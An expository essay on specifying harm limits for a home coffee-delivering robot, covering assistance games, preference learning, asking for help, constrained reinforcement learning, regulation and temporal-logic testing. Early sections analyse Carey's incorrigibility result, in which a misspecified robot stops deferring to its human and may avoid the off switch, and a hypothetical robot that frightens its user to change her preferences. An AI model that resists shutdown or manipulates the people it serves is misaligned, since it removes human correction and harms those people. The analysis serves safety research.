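Bayesian updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose a robot considers only two possibilities, that the user wants her coffee quickly or that she wants it hot. If she flinches and says "careful!", the best explanation available to the robot may be that she is worried about the coffee getting cold, so it speeds up.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that such errors can remove the robot's reason to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54. The robot then prefers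 the risky action whichever outcome is real, so it has nothing to learn from the human's orders. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the human can gain in all other cases together.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the decision uses the same faulty values. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey, the human can obtain an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path on which nobody can press the switch, the loss returns. Carey tries several repairs:

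- A large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed robot shut itself down too, so it does no useful work.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have gained by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

The games use invented numbers, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. They are still directly relevant to the theorems about deferring, which assume that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, and that it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small verified module. The same argument applies to the floor, because if the robot calculates it from its learned model of what people want, one error can disable both the floor and the off switch.

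### Learning constraints from what people do

Nobody can list every preference in advance, so a robot has to infer some of them from evidence. The evidence may be the reward function that its designers wrote. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, the robot treats that function as a clue to what the designers wanted and not as the goal itself. It assumes that they were likely to write a function r̃ if the resulting behaviour in their test environment was good by their true standard r:

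P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the value under r of the behaviour that r̃ produced there, and a high β again means careful designers. Suppose that the designers tested the coffee robot in an empty kitchen. Their function gives no penalty for passing close to visitors, but it would have worked equally well in that kitchen if they cared a great deal about visitors. Both possibilities therefore remain open, and a robot that plans cautiously keeps its distance. For the same reason, it may avoid rugs, balloons and anything else that the kitchen didn't contain.

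Demonstrations can reveal constraints through the shortcuts people don't take. Suppose a carer with no constraint in mind would choose the direct route 70% of the time because it is shorter. If ten recorded deliveries all go the long way round, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so the carer was almost certainly avoiding something. The recordings don't show whether it was a visitor, the rug she was standing on or the draught from the window, and each explanation leads to different behaviour once the visitor moves.

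The inference also depends on the 70%, which comes from a model of how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the usual models, such as those that assume people always or usually choose the best action. Human behaviour is more complicated than any of these models, so the paper derives mathematically how far human behaviour can depart from each before the robot draws wrong conclusions about what someone wants. A later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), suggests that even mild errors in the model can rule out a guarantee of accurate inference. Some of its results depend on a particular way of measuring the distance between reward functions, but the analysis is still a strong reason not to derive a limit on injuries from demonstrations alone.

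People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm away or telling it to stop. A push gives more information than a demonstration about what was wrong at that moment, but the robot still has to infer the reason for it. If its model contains only the height and speed of the cup, it will interpret a push away from someone's face as a preference about height or speed. Andreea Bobu and others proposed in 2018 that the robot check how well its model can explain a correction, and learn less from one that it explains badly. This prevents the robot from learning the wrong preference, but someone still has to add the missing feature before it can learn the right one.

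People can also express preferences directly in language, for example by pointing out a coffee spill to the robot. They can even state preferences about situations that have never occurred. But "keep that away from me" leaves open whether "that" is the cup or the robot, how far away is far enough, and whether the request still applies tomorrow. The robot can resolve some of this uncertainty by asking.

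### Preferences that change

The standard assistance game represents the user's preferences with a parameter θ that doesn't change during the game, but real users grow more confident, become frailer or change their minds. A robot that treats old evidence as evidence about a fixed θ will then become more certain of something that is no longer true. Designers can give evidence less weight as it ages, but they have to choose how quickly the weight falls, and a rare fear that the user mentioned once will be among the first things the robot stops taking into account.

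The problem is worse if the robot's own behaviour changes what people want. Suppose its score always uses the user's current preferences, and that one frightening delivery would leave her indifferent to hot cups. The robot would score 107 less on that delivery than if it had taken the detour, but 3 more on each later one, because it could take the direct route. It would be ahead after 36 more deliveries, so at one coffee a day, a robot that plans two months ahead would score higher by frightening her.

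The designers could score the robot by the preferences she had before it arrived, but the score would then ignore any change of mind she had for good reasons. A floor helps because it stays fixed when she gets used to something, but it would prevent this scheme only if its writer had included severe fright among the harms. Benavoli and colleagues mention a related observation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that an agent which plans over time may accept a worse outcome now to influence how its shutdown button is used later, though their own model leaves out time.

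### When to ask for help

AI models differ greatly in how often they ask for clarification by default. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three language models on placing pieces according to someone's instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns when it received the pieces as text and in 16.7% when it received them as images. The figures were 8.8% and 6.2% for GPT-5.5, and 1.6% and 3.5% for GPT-4.1. All three asked more when their own probabilities were more spread out, which is encouraging. But replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 would cut the number of questions by more than half without anyone having chosen that as a safety setting.

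Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, make the choice explicit. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, which may be badly wrong.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
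4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect N example scenarios (they used 400) and label the correct option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the basic method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets q̂ to the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 8%.

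For a new scenario from the same source, the options kept include the correct one at least 85% of the time, however bad the model's probabilities are, though a robot with a worse model has to ask for help more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. It also uses a slightly stricter threshold, so that with 99% confidence the guarantee holds for the particular examples collected.

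Two of the tests used real robots:

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Tasks with a question | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the first test and raised it by half in the second. The robot needed help often, though less often than with a simpler rule that kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total. With that rule, the robot asked for help in 81% of kitchen tasks to achieve the same share of correct plans. When GPT-3.5, an older model, replaced Google's PaLM 2, the share of correct plans in the kitchen scenarios stayed at 87%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

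The 85% guarantee covers only the plan, which is why the kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues assume that the text correctly describes the objects present, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers faithfully. They also assume that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, so a guarantee calibrated in an office kitchen doesn't extend to a care home.

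The guarantee also counts every mistake equally. In the invented case, a robot that always takes the direct route is right for 95% of users, so it meets a 95% target without asking anyone, even though each of its mistakes incurs the loss of 100. A 99% target would make it ask at least sometimes, but would also lead to needless questions about which mug to use. For safety, the threshold needs to depend on how bad a mistake would be, as it does when the robot maximises expected value.

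Later work addresses some of the other gaps. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) observes that poorly chosen scores produce large sets of options and so too many questions. Its system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes them in words and has a vision-language model judge them, which yields more accurate probabilities before calibration and fewer requests for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold on complete runs of the task instead of on single decisions. A run in which the robot chooses correctly and then drops the cup counts as a failure, which closes the gap between 85% and 76%. The criterion is still whether the run succeeded, so serving cold coffee and scalding someone can count equally as failures.

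### Asking the wrong person

Calibration doesn't correct for inaccurate answers. Suppose a share e of the users who mind the cup say "it's fine" out of politeness. Asking is then worth 7.85 − 5.35e, so the detour is better once e exceeds about 16%. A robot that assumes honest answers will keep asking even then, and its record will show a high rate of satisfied users.

The answer may also come from someone who isn't at risk. Suppose the cup passes close to the visitor's face, with the same payoffs and probabilities for the visitor, and the robot asks the user. The user wants her coffee and says yes. She doesn't know about the visitor's burn, so her answer contains no information about it. The robot incurs the penalty for asking and takes the direct route, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 4.5 if it hadn't asked. It also leaves a record of the user's consent, although the visitor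 was never asked.

The assistance game doesn't represent this problem, because it has only one human, who knows the goal and receives the reward. KnowNo also has only one person, who gives the instruction and resolves the ambiguity. A specification for a robot in a shared room therefore has to state whose answer counts for which harm, and in this case the visitor's answer has to count. If she can't answer because she is asleep or two years old, the detour is the better choice, since it is worth 7 whether she minds or not.

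## Which form the constraint takes and where the limit is set

Even a robot that asks the right person and gets an honest answer will sometimes spill coffee on someone, so the specification has to state how much harm it allows. Its writer first chooses a quantity to limit, such as the average harm per delivery or the chance of any harm at all, and then sets the limit. The quantity determines which harms a policy can trade against each other, so changing it can reverse the ranking of two policies.

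### The constrained Markov decision process

Research on training robots within safety limits often uses a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds one or more costs c_i, each with a limit b_i. In the standard form, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training has to

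maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b_i for every i.

The costs represent the harms, but the formalism does not specify baselines, affected parties or preferences, so whoever defines the costs has to build these into them.

Discounting, though convenient for rewards, is an odd way to treat injuries. If γ is 0.99, a scald 100 steps into the delivery counts 37% as much as one at the start. The coffee robot picks up the cup in an empty kitchen and reaches the people later, so discounting reduces the weight of the most dangerous part of the trip.

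A limit on an expected value also permits gambling. Suppose the limit is 8 scalds to the visitor per 10,000 deliveries. The direct route causes 12 and the detour 4, so a robot that tosses a coin before each delivery averages 8 and complies. If the direct route earns more reward, the coin toss is the best way to combine the two routes within the limit, though a visitor who is burned may not accept it as an explanation.

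### What each form of limit lets a policy trade

Let C be the total harm in one delivery, without discounting, and T the number of steps.

| Form of limit | Requirement | What a policy can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ b | One severe scald for many mild ones, or one reckless delivery for many careful ones |
| Average per step | E[C / T] ≤ b | Harm for time, since a longer delivery may contain more harm |
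| Expected worst moment | E[max c_t] ≤ b | Repetition, since a second scald no worse than the first adds nothing |
| Probability of a violation | P(C > b) ≤ ε | Severity, since every result above b counts the same |
| Mean of the worst tail | CVaR_α(C) ≤ b | Anything that happens outside the worst share α of deliveries |
| Never | C = 0 on every trajectory that the world model allows | No harm at all, only usefulness |

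Gu and colleagues list the expected total, the average per step and the probability of a violation as the usual limits on whole trajectories. The average per step is the easiest to exploit, because a robot can lower it by waiting in the kitchen before each delivery. The expected worst moment suits harms such as contact force, where the peak causes most of the damage. The counterfactual constraint on simulated vehicles similarly used the worst violation.

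The mean of the worst tail is known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. To calculate it, one sorts the deliveries by harm and averages over the worst share α. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / α }.

The best z is the level of harm that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. CVaR gives rare disasters more weight than an average does, but it's a poor limit on its own. If α is 0.1%, a robot that mildly scalds someone in every delivery has the same CVaR as one that does so in one delivery in a thousand.

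A limit of "never" doesn't allow any violations in exchange for better performance, but whether a policy meets it depends on the world model, and all three coffee policies break it. Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero can ruin a policy's performance. It seems best to reserve "never" for events that an engineer can rule out by design, such as the arm moving while a technician has the cover off.

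### Two policies with the same average

Suppose that over 10,000 deliveries each, policy A causes 100 scalds of severity 1 and policy B causes one scald of severity 100. No delivery results in more than one scald.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severity per delivery | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected worst moment | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any scald | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mean of the worst 1% of deliveries | 1 | 1 |
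| Mean of the worst 0.1% of deliveries | 1 | 10 |
| Worst delivery | 1 | 100 |

An expected-cost limit can't distinguish policy A from policy B. Neither can a limit on CVaR over the worst 1% of the 10,000 deliveries, because it averages B's severe scald with 99 deliveries in which nothing happened. Over the worst 0.1%, B's CVaR is ten times A's. A cap of 50 scalds of any severity favours B instead, since B passes with one scald and A fails with 100.

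The tie in the first row also depends on the severity scale. If a doctor rates B's scald at 90 instead of 100, B has the lower average.

Separate limits for mild and severe harm avoid much of this. Suppose the specification allows 50 scalds of any severity per 10,000 deliveries, and at most 0.1 with a severity of 50 or more. A then fails the first limit and B fails the second. The writer has to say where severe harm begins, but not how many mild scalds equal one severe scald. The same two limits can apply to each person as well as to the total. But a limit of 0.1 per 10,000 is hard to check, because observing such rare events takes a great many trials.

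### Penalties, constraints and priorities

A designer can also subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, which sets how many points each scald subtracts but doesn't limit the number of scalds. Suppose each delivery is worth 10 points by the direct route and 9 by the detour, and each scald to the visitor subtracts λ points. Over 10,000 deliveries, the direct route earns 10,000 more points before penalties and causes 8 more scalds, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 1,250. For a user in a hurry, the direct route might be worth 12 points, and λ would then have to exceed 3,750. With λ set at 2,000, the robot would take the detour for the first user but the direct route for the user in a hurry, whose visitors would be at greater risk. With a constraint of 4 scalds, it would take the detour in both homes.

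In practice, many training methods enforce a constraint through a penalty whose size they adjust as they go:

λ ← λ + α · (J_C − b).

Here J_C is the current expected cost and α is a step size. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, once the cost is under the limit.

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, point out that penalty methods guarantee compliance only once training has converged. A robot that is still learning in someone's home can do damage before then. Their method limits expected damage throughout by using

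E[damage] ≤ p · d_max ≤ D_safe,

where p is the probability that the robot violates a safety constraint and d_max is the most damage it could do if it did. They assume that d_max grows in proportion to the largest torque that the motors may apply. In suitable units, the torque limit is then D_safe / p′, where p′ is a pessimistic prediction of p after the next update. If D_safe is 1, a robot with p′ = 0.5 gets a torque limit of 2, and one with p′ = 0.1 gets 10. A new robot therefore starts out weak and gains strength as it proves reliable.

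The bound is conservative. A policy with 99 scalds of severity 1 and one of severity 100 has an expected severity of about 0.02 per delivery, but the bound is 1 because it counts every scald as severity 100. The bound also depends on a link between torque and damage that Held and colleagues assume but don't measure. For hot coffee this link is weak, since a cup that tips over gently burns as badly as one the arm flings.

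A strict priority order has neither a penalty weight nor a limit. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes one that the company nuTonomy used in its driverless cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, with 0 for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. The rule on injuries, for example, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. If every pair of rules is ranked, this is a lexicographic order, which suits shutdown commands better than injuries.

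Rulebooks partly avoid the trouble with injuries because a rule can have a threshold. One of nuTonomy's rules penalises a car only when it passes within a set distance of an obstacle. All wider paths score 0, so lower-ranked rules determine which of them is best. Similarly, a rule that counted only the visitor's scalds above 4 per 10,000 would score the detour and standing still equally, and a lower-ranked rule about the user could then favour the detour.

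A rulebook also ranks the options when all of them are bad. If a specification allows 10 scalds in total, none of the three coffee policies complies, so a constrained decision process limited to them has no solution. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of infeasibility, so that a car facing an unavoidable collision can still pick the least catastrophic outcome. That is useful while the robot is moving, but a ranking always puts some option first, so it can't by itself show that a robot is too dangerous to sell.

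The order of the rules can have uncomfortable results. In one experiment, a car driving at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead and can't stop in time. If all collisions have the same priority, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If collisions for which it would be at fault have higher priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic, which is a harder impact but one for which it is less to blame.

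### A robot trained under an average limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model as a constrained Markov decision process. They started with a model that had learned by imitation to move around simulated homes and handle objects, and continued its training by trial and error in a set of 150,000 simulated homes. The program recorded a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of violation:

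- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- disturbing fragile objects near the one it was handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is on

They set the limit at 20% of the cost of an earlier method, FLaRe, which trains only for task success. The table compares the result with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that has a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the success rate and average cost per run in homes the robots hadn't seen before.

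| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and the success rate was about 3 percentage points higher on average. In a separate comparison, every fixed penalty that met the limit gave a lower success rate than the constraint did. On tasks designed to be impossible, the constrained policy's average cost was 2.2, against 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost in the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, so the training scenes mattered as well as the constraint.

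These are strong results for the method, but a limit on average cost still allows occasional runs with a high cost. The limit for the search task was about 2.3, so a policy with nine zero-cost runs and a tenth with a cost of 20 would meet it. Zhang and colleagues report that their policy had no run with a cost above 10. That is reassuring, but the constraint didn't require it, and they leave training with CVaR to later work.

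The training added the five kinds of violation together, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another. In a breakdown by kind, corners and unseen obstacles made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and both fell sharply, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. If the breakdown covers the 200 test runs of the search task, that is an increase from 4 contacts to 13, which could be due to chance or to one robot getting stuck against a stove. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five kinds, but that is true only compared with the model they started from. A separate limit for each kind would have exposed the increase.

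Every violation counts as 1, whether the robot brushes a wall or touches a hot stove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that violations would need to be weighted by severity in real use. None of the five kinds of violation concerns injury to people.

The average also depends on what the homes look like. In the search task it stayed under the limit in unfamiliar homes, but changing their colours, lighting or materials raised it to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit in every case. The limit is also a share of another policy's violations, so it rises if that policy commits more of them. For finding and picking up an object, 20% of FLaRe's violations in testing is 8.7 per run, which few people would accept at home. Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, but they report no failure rates.

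Later work tries to tighten the constraint. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected cost leave some violations in place or make robots too cautious. Its method uses camera images to estimate which states are still safe, pursues the task within those states, and concentrates on recovery near their boundary. The reported cost is on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, but still above zero. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps explicit cost constraints but calculates the costs from a video model's predictions of what the robot's actions will lead to, so how well the limit works depends on how accurate those predictions are.

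*VLSA* (2025) objects that training treats safety as a soft goal, and instead adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs. Explicit constraints don't prevent every collision either. English (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, uses them to steer the model's movements and reports 82.8% collision avoidance on a standard test, which means collisions in about one case in six.

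### Where the number comes from

Engineers often take limits from functional safety standards, which cover protective systems such as emergency stops. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 2 allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. These figures suit the circuit that cuts the motor's power, but they don't transfer easily to a learned policy, because the policy can carry a cup too close to the visitor, or regularly spill coffee, while every component, including the emergency stop, is working properly.

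A second source for the limit is the performance of a competent human. Suppose a careful carer would scald the user 10 times and the visitor 3 times per 10,000 deliveries. None of the three policies is that good, so none would pass. The comparison is easy to explain to the people at risk, but someone has to decide how competent that human should be, and hardly anyone records how often carers spill coffee. The carer also has to work under the same conditions as the robot, with the same cup and the same visitor in the way.

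A limit based on how many scalds occurred before the robot was introduced is more lenient. It allows 40 for the user and 4 for the visitor, which again permits the detour but not the direct route. However, this limit becomes laxer as the user becomes frailer. If she would scald herself 400 times without the robot, the robot could scald her 399 times and still count as an improvement, so the limit works better as a minimum requirement than as a target.

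A fourth approach, from British law, requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a detour would lower the total from 24 scalds to 16 but add 30 seconds to each delivery. Over 10,000 deliveries, that is 83 hours of waiting, or about 10 hours for each scald prevented. Someone has to judge whether that is grossly disproportionate. The burden of adding a lid to the cup would almost certainly not be grossly disproportionate, so the principle also guards against tuning the policy while ignoring an easier fix.

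The principle is usually applied between an upper and a lower limit on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable, and that one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits are for risk of death, and there are no equivalent figures for scalds.

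Who chooses among these sources also matters. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, contrast licensing, in which an expert agency sets the standard and tests a technology before use, with risk assessment, in which developers analyse and reduce the risks themselves. They warn that developers who define safety on their own may fail to build systems that are safe for everyone. Censi and colleagues, who work for a developer, similarly want national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion.

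### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery sold in the European Union. These requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment. The regulation aims for a high level of protection for people, "in particular consumers and professional users", and, where appropriate, for pets, property and the environment.

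It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure designed to eliminate a risk or, if that isn't possible, reduce it, and whose failure could increase the risk. A filter that stops the robot near a visitor fits this definition, but the policy for carrying the coffee probably doesn't.

The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of product that an outside body has to assess. One category covers safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A learned person detector that triggers the emergency stop could fall into this category, though a manufacturer might argue that a network no longer evolves if its training ended before the sale.

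The Commission can change this list, but to do so it has to combine the probability of harm with its severity. The criteria include how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how often and for how long they are exposed, and whether they can avoid it. These criteria cover much of what a limit should reflect, but they are for classifying types of machine and don't set a maximum number of scalds.

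The design requirements use similar language. The ergonomics provision, as reproduced on the website Certifico, requires that the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress be "eliminated or reduced to the minimum possible". This makes fear something to limit, but the provision names the operator and not the visitor.

The regulation may not cover the coffee robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use to the extent that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a manufacturer could argue that a home robot is such an appliance.

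The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act also don't yet bind makers of robots classed as machinery, though accounts differ on why. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) instead describes machinery as still under the Act, with compliance deferred until 2 August 2028. The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026.

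### Per delivery, per hour or per fleet

A limit also needs a unit. Suppose the robot stays switched on all day, carries four cups and takes three minutes for each by the detour. The following figures all describe the same policy, counting scalds to both people:

| Unit | Scalds on the detour |
|---|---|
| Delivery | 24 in 10,000 |
| Hour of carrying coffee | 1 in 21 hours |
| Hour switched on | 1 in 2,500 hours |
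| Robot and year | 3.5 |
| Fleet of 10,000 robots and day | 96 |

A manufacturer would prefer to quote the first or third figure, and a journalist the last. The yearly figure is probably the most informative for the household, because most people would hesitate to buy a robot that scalds someone every three or four months, even if 99.76% of its deliveries go well.

The unit can also change which policy looks safer. If the direct route takes two minutes, 10,000 deliveries take 333 hours and cause 20 scalds, or 0.060 per hour. The detour takes 500 hours for the same deliveries and causes 24 scalds, or 0.048 per hour. The detour therefore looks safer per hour, even though it causes more scalds per delivery. A limit per task measures scalds against the deliveries people want, so it avoids rewarding slowness.

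For large fleets, a limit on the accident rate can sound extremely strict and still permit many accidents. Held and colleagues give the example of fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles for driverless cars. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars covered all of them, this limit would allow about 3,000 major accidents annually. A fixed limit on the fleet's total can be broken just because the fleet grows, even if no household is in more danger than before. If the limit is 100 scalds a day, a fleet of 10,000 coffee robots that causes 96 complies, but once the manufacturer sells another 500 robots, the same scald rate produces about 101 and breaks the limit.

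## Testing the definition and testing a policy against it

Suppose the company behind the coffee robot allows at most 20 scalds to the user and 4 to the visitor per 10,000 deliveries. The company must then check whether this specification matches what it intended, and whether the policy satisfies the specification. It can use test deliveries only for the second check, because a robot can consistently meet a badly written requirement.

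### Writing requirements over time

Scalds are rare, so testers also want rules they can check on every delivery. Many such rules depend on the order of events. For example, the robot should open its gripper only after the cup is on the table. *MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that recent safety tests built on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, mainly check one state at a time and so handle order poorly.

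Temporal logic can express order. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". One rule for the coffee robot might be

always( cup grasped → (cup steady until cup released) ),

where the arrow means "if … then". Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, use a version of this logic for recordings of finite length, in which each basic statement is true or false at each step. A program turns every rule into a monitor that reads the recording step by step and reports violations.

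Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and time intervals. It also gives each recording a number for how far it satisfies or violates a formula, which *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) calls quantitative robustness. Take the rule that for the first 60 seconds, the visitor must always be at least 1.2 m away or the robot must drive no faster than 0.74 m/s. With d for the distance and v for the speed, the robustness is

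min over time of max(d − 1.2, 0.74 − v).

If the visitor is 1.0 m away and the robot is moving at 0.80 m/s at the worst moment, the result is −0.06. This number mixes metres with metres per second, so we can't compare it with a cup that tilts 2 degrees too far. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each excess by a fixed scale. A contact force of 200 N scores 0, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1.

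### Checks on the specification

The writer can run five checks before anyone tests a policy in earnest.

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Look for a useful policy that passes | Nothing passes, or only robots that leave the coffee in the kitchen |
| Try a motionless robot, and one that shifts harm to people nobody counts | Either of them passes |
| Replay known accidents | The monitor finds no violation in a recording of a scald |
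| Vary each assumption | An equally reasonable threshold puts a different policy first |
| Show borderline cases to the people affected | They call a delivery dangerous that the specification allows, or the reverse |

The coffee specification passes the first check on paper because the detour meets both limits exactly. For rules in signal temporal logic, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives a method for checking whether any behaviour could satisfy them. This catches contradictions, such as one rule requiring the coffee to cross a 10 m room within 60 seconds and another limiting the robot to 0.1 m/s. It doesn't establish that a real robot could comply. In one of the simulated kitchen tasks that Fan and colleagues scored, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Either the task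 can't be done without hard contact or the rule is too strict, and Fan and colleagues leave whoever writes the specification to decide which.

Recordings of competent people help decide such cases. Huang and colleagues ran their monitors on human demonstrations of kitchen tasks and found violations in 0.73% of the checks, compared with 6.6% for the robot policies. A careful operator can therefore usually follow the rules.

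A motionless coffee robot fails because the user scalds herself 40 times, but it would pass if the company had set only the visitor's limit. This mistake is easy to make in temporal logic, where "if A then B" counts as true if A never happens. A robot that never picks up the cup satisfies every rule about how to hold it. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure how many of a task's rules a run triggers. They also gave one policy a long list of safety instructions, which mostly made it less useful. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%.

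The opposite error is a specification that ranks an accident above doing nothing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined nine published reward functions for training driverless cars, and seven of them scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than leaving the car parked. The paper also calculates how often a car may crash before a reward function scores staying parked higher than driving. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The same calculation applies to the coffee robot. If a delivery earns 10 points, a scald loses 2,000 and standing still earns 0, delivering scores higher than standing still until the robot scalds someone in 0.5% of deliveries, or 50 per 10,000. To match the visitor's limit of 4 per 10,000, the penalty would have to be 25,000.

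The tester has to write deliberately bad policies to find harm that shifts to other people. One such policy might leave the cup at the edge of a low table, where it could scald a toddler, and that injury would count towards neither limit.

Replaying accidents exposes rules that give wrong results. Huang and colleagues publish a readable template much like the rule about keeping the cup steady until its release. They found that a monitor applying it literally can miss real violations and report false ones. If an object slips out of a closing gripper and lands, the monitor may count this as a release and report no violation. If the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, the monitor reports a violation because it has detected no release. They replaced the rule with two longer ones, and their ten templates became 20 rules in the program. Someone who approves the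 readable templates has therefore not approved the rules that the monitor enforces.

Fan and colleagues applied different thresholds to the same recordings. The share of kitchen runs counted as safe was 26.3% with a force limit of 100 N, 49.1% at 200 N and 76.8% at 500 N. They conclude that the ranking of policies is largely stable under moderate changes. This is true on average, but the average includes a limit on joint torque that no policy came near. When they raised the force limit from 200 N to 500 N, the safest policy lost first place or tied for it in all five sets of tasks, so a manufacturer who advertised the safest robot would have to justify the 200 N limit.

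### Asking people about cases, not formulas

Showing people the formulas is a poor way to run the last check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether rules in signal temporal logic would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag without running into opponents. Each person judged 30 cases and chose between three answers: the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no plan can satisfy them. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to approve rules, including bad ones. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were also overconfident.

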